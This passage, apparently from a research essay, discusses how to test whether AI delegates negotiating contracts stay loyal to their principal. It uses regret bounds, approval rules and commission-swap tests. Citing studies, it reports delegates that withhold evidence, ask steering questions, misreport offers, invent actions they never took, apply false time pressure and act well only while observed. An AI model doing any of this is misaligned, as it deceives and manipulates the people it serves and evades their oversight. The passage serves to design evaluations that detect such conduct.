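The informed delegate failed the limit of 25 because the evaluator didn't know what the delegate knew. The evaluator could therefore let a delegate submit evidence about its principal, turn that evidence into preference statements, and apply the limit to the smaller set. If the emails show that the illustrator made the past choice imagined earlier, B is a proven best deal, so its maximum regret is 0 and the delegate passes.

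Accurate evidence lets contract B pass the regret limit of 25 when B is right, but a disloyal delegate can't use it to pass a contract that would lose the illustrator more than 25 points. Every true statement leaves her real weighting in the set, so a contract's maximum regret never falls below what she actually loses. If she weights the issues equally, for example, contract A's maximum regret stays at 30 whatever true evidence the delegate submits.

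A disloyal delegate can still gain by withholding evidence. If its commission is on C, it can keep the emails to itself, sign C with a score of 23 and leave the illustrator 18 points worse off. The evaluator should therefore have the full record of what the delegate had access to, not only what it chose to submit, although the illustrator may not want to share all her emails. The delegate could also misquote her, or tell her stories that shape her preferences and then submit what she says as evidence. Some of what a delegate has learned may also come from many small hints that don't translate into inequalities. In these cases it would be better to ask her directly.

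### Requiring a question before the delegate uses slack

An evaluator could require the delegate to ask its principal before signing a deal above the limit, instead of failing the deal. With a limit of 25, the delegate may sign C without asking but has to ask before signing A or B. The loyal delegate can still sign B, and the delegate paid for signing A has to give the illustrator a chance to refuse.

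*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) shows how to score such a rule in SovereignNegotiation-Bench. Each simulated principal sets one threshold above which the delegate may accept an offer on its own and a lower one below which it must never accept. Between the two, it must ask first. A program can check this from the log, since an agreement in the middle band without earlier approval is a breach. Asking uses only one of the delegate's ten turns. Even so, the 17 models tested agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the necessary approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model.

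A disloyal delegate can also choose its question to serve another interest. Suppose the illustrator has not yet ranked anything, and the delegate asks whether she cares more about the fee or her rights. She honestly says the fee, and the delegate signs A, which pays the most. A is consistent with her answer, but neither of them mentioned the schedule, on which A scores 30 and B scores 100. A's maximum regret was 70 before the question and is still 70 after it.

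Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this tactic on simulated shoppers. Each task had two products that differed mainly on two attributes and were equal on a third. One language model asked the shopper a single question, and another chose a product without knowing which was sponsored. When Li told the questioner to compare the sponsored product's best attribute with the irrelevant third one, the share of sponsored choices rose from 40% to 70%. The shopper's outcome got worse in 12 of 40 cases and better in none. An AI judge examined 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, but a separate rating of whether the question had covered the relevant trade-off flagged all 20.

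The harmful instruction was very explicit. When Li told the questioner only that the platform would benefit from one product and that the questioner should still be helpful, no choices changed. The shoppers were also simulated, but Li cites an experiment with real people, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), in which 2,012 participants chose e-books. An AI that actively promoted randomly selected titles made people much more likely to choose them than prominent search placement did. But when participants could trade their book for a dollar, the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the two groups. Either the persuasion did them little harm or it also changed what they wanted.

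Li also tried a remedy based on maximum regret. After the first answer, the program calculated minimax regret. It made the choice if this was at most 0.05 and otherwise asked a neutral second question. Most products were worth between 0.5 and 0.8 on the same scale. The program could choose immediately in 34 of 40 cases after a neutral first question, but in only 16 after a manipulative one. With the second question, average regret fell to 0.0008, the same as when the first question was neutral. Since a good first question would have achieved as much, it seems simpler for the evaluator to fix the rule for choosing questions, or at least to credit the delegate for a question only if the answer reduces the maximum regret of the deal it then signs.

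A delegate may also misinform its principal when consulting them. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. Agents that could consult a simulated user got 13.7% more for that user on average, and consulting only at the start produced about half of this gain. But in 14.3% of games, agents misreported offers to their own users, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or put them under false time pressure. This behaviour did not correlate with payouts, so a score based on the final deal would not reveal it. When the delegate consults the illustrator, she should therefore see the publisher's written offers as well as the delegate's description of them.

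If she turns out to have no preference between A and B, asking her more questions will not remove the slack. The evaluator can still stop the platform from exploiting it by fixing a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as a coin flip.

### Looking for one function that explains every choice

An evaluator with many deals can also look for patterns. If a delegate works for one illustrator throughout and always signs the best contract for her, then at least one admissible weighting explains all its choices. To test this, the evaluator finds the weighting most favourable to the delegate and adds up the losses that remain:

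$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k r_k(w),$$

where $r_k(w)$ is again the loss in negotiation $k$. This is the most charitable counterpart of joint maximum regret. Each loss is the largest of several linear functions, so the minimum takes one linear program. Checking the corners is not enough here, because C's smallest loss, 3 points, occurs inside the triangle.

If the total is zero, a single admissible function explains the whole record. If the delegate signs C twice, the total is 6. A large total is evidence that something other than the illustrator's preferences is influencing the choices, such as a commission that moves from contract to contract.

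A steady bias passes this test. A delegate that always signs A scores zero, because the weighting 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 explains every choice. A platform that takes a percentage of the fee ranks contracts just as the illustrator would if she cared only about the fee, and her statements allow for that possibility. Wu and colleagues found that, on average, models recommended the expensive sponsored flight to apparently wealthy users 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%. Wealthy people may well care less about price, so if the flights had differed in comfort, this bias could have passed for sensible tailoring.

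To expose a steady bias, the evaluator needs to know more about what principals want. It could ask a random sample of illustrators whether they prefer A or B before they learn which one their delegate signed. If many say B but the delegate signed A for nearly all of them, the delegate isn't serving them well, although it may be uninformed rather than disloyal.

A loyal delegate can also fail the test. Suppose it signs A with one publisher and signs B with a second, whose contracts are the same except that A pays one more fee point. The first choice requires A to be at least as good as B, and the second requires B to be at least as good as the improved A. No admissible weighting satisfies both. Yet signing A once and B once is a reasonable hedge when the delegate doesn't know her weights, and it is better for her than signing C twice. A small tolerance helps here, because one weighting comes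 within 0.6 points of explaining both choices.

### Swapping who profits

A more direct test is to run the same negotiation twice, with the same statements, publisher and contracts, and change only which contract earns the commission. A loyal delegate should choose the same way both times. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that a single conversation is not enough because a response can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user, so the evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the commercial influence.

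Some of the experiments above work this way. Li ran every combination of products and preferences twice, once with each product sponsored, and Wu and colleagues drew new sponsors at random for each trial. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) instead checks individual responses for signs that a vendor's payment influenced the decision. The model passed all three scenarios that involved such a payment, but three scenarios out of 47 provide very little evidence of loyalty.

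An evaluator can run a swap test without knowing the illustrator's weights. Suppose the delegate signs A when A earns the commission and B when B does. If she prefers one contract to the other, the delegate signed the wrong one in one of the two runs. The evaluator can't tell how much she lost, or whether the delegate signed the wrong one in the real negotiation, but has shown that the commission decided the outcome.

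One pair of runs can't show whether the commission sways a delegate whose choices vary. An honest delegate that picks A or B by coin flip will match the commission both times in a quarter of such pairs. The evaluator has to repeat the test and compare how often the delegate signs A when A pays the commission and when B does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 40 runs for each arrangement. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes nearly 400 for each.

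With more contracts, the evaluator could assign the commission at random in every negotiation and fit a statistical model of the delegate's choices. Allouah and colleagues similarly estimated how much a sponsored tag or a top-row position changed a product's chance of selection, alongside its price and ratings. The model for the illustrator's delegate would include fee, schedule, rights and commission. The illustrator has no reason to care about the commission, so any clear effect it has on the delegate's choices is evidence of disloyalty.

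The swap has to change the cause of the bias. If a developer that takes a percentage of the fee has trained its model to favour high-fee contracts, the model may keep favouring them regardless of its instructions about commissions. It would then sign A in both runs and pass. An outside evaluator also can't change who actually profits without the platform's cooperation, and a delegate that recognises the test could behave well until it is over.
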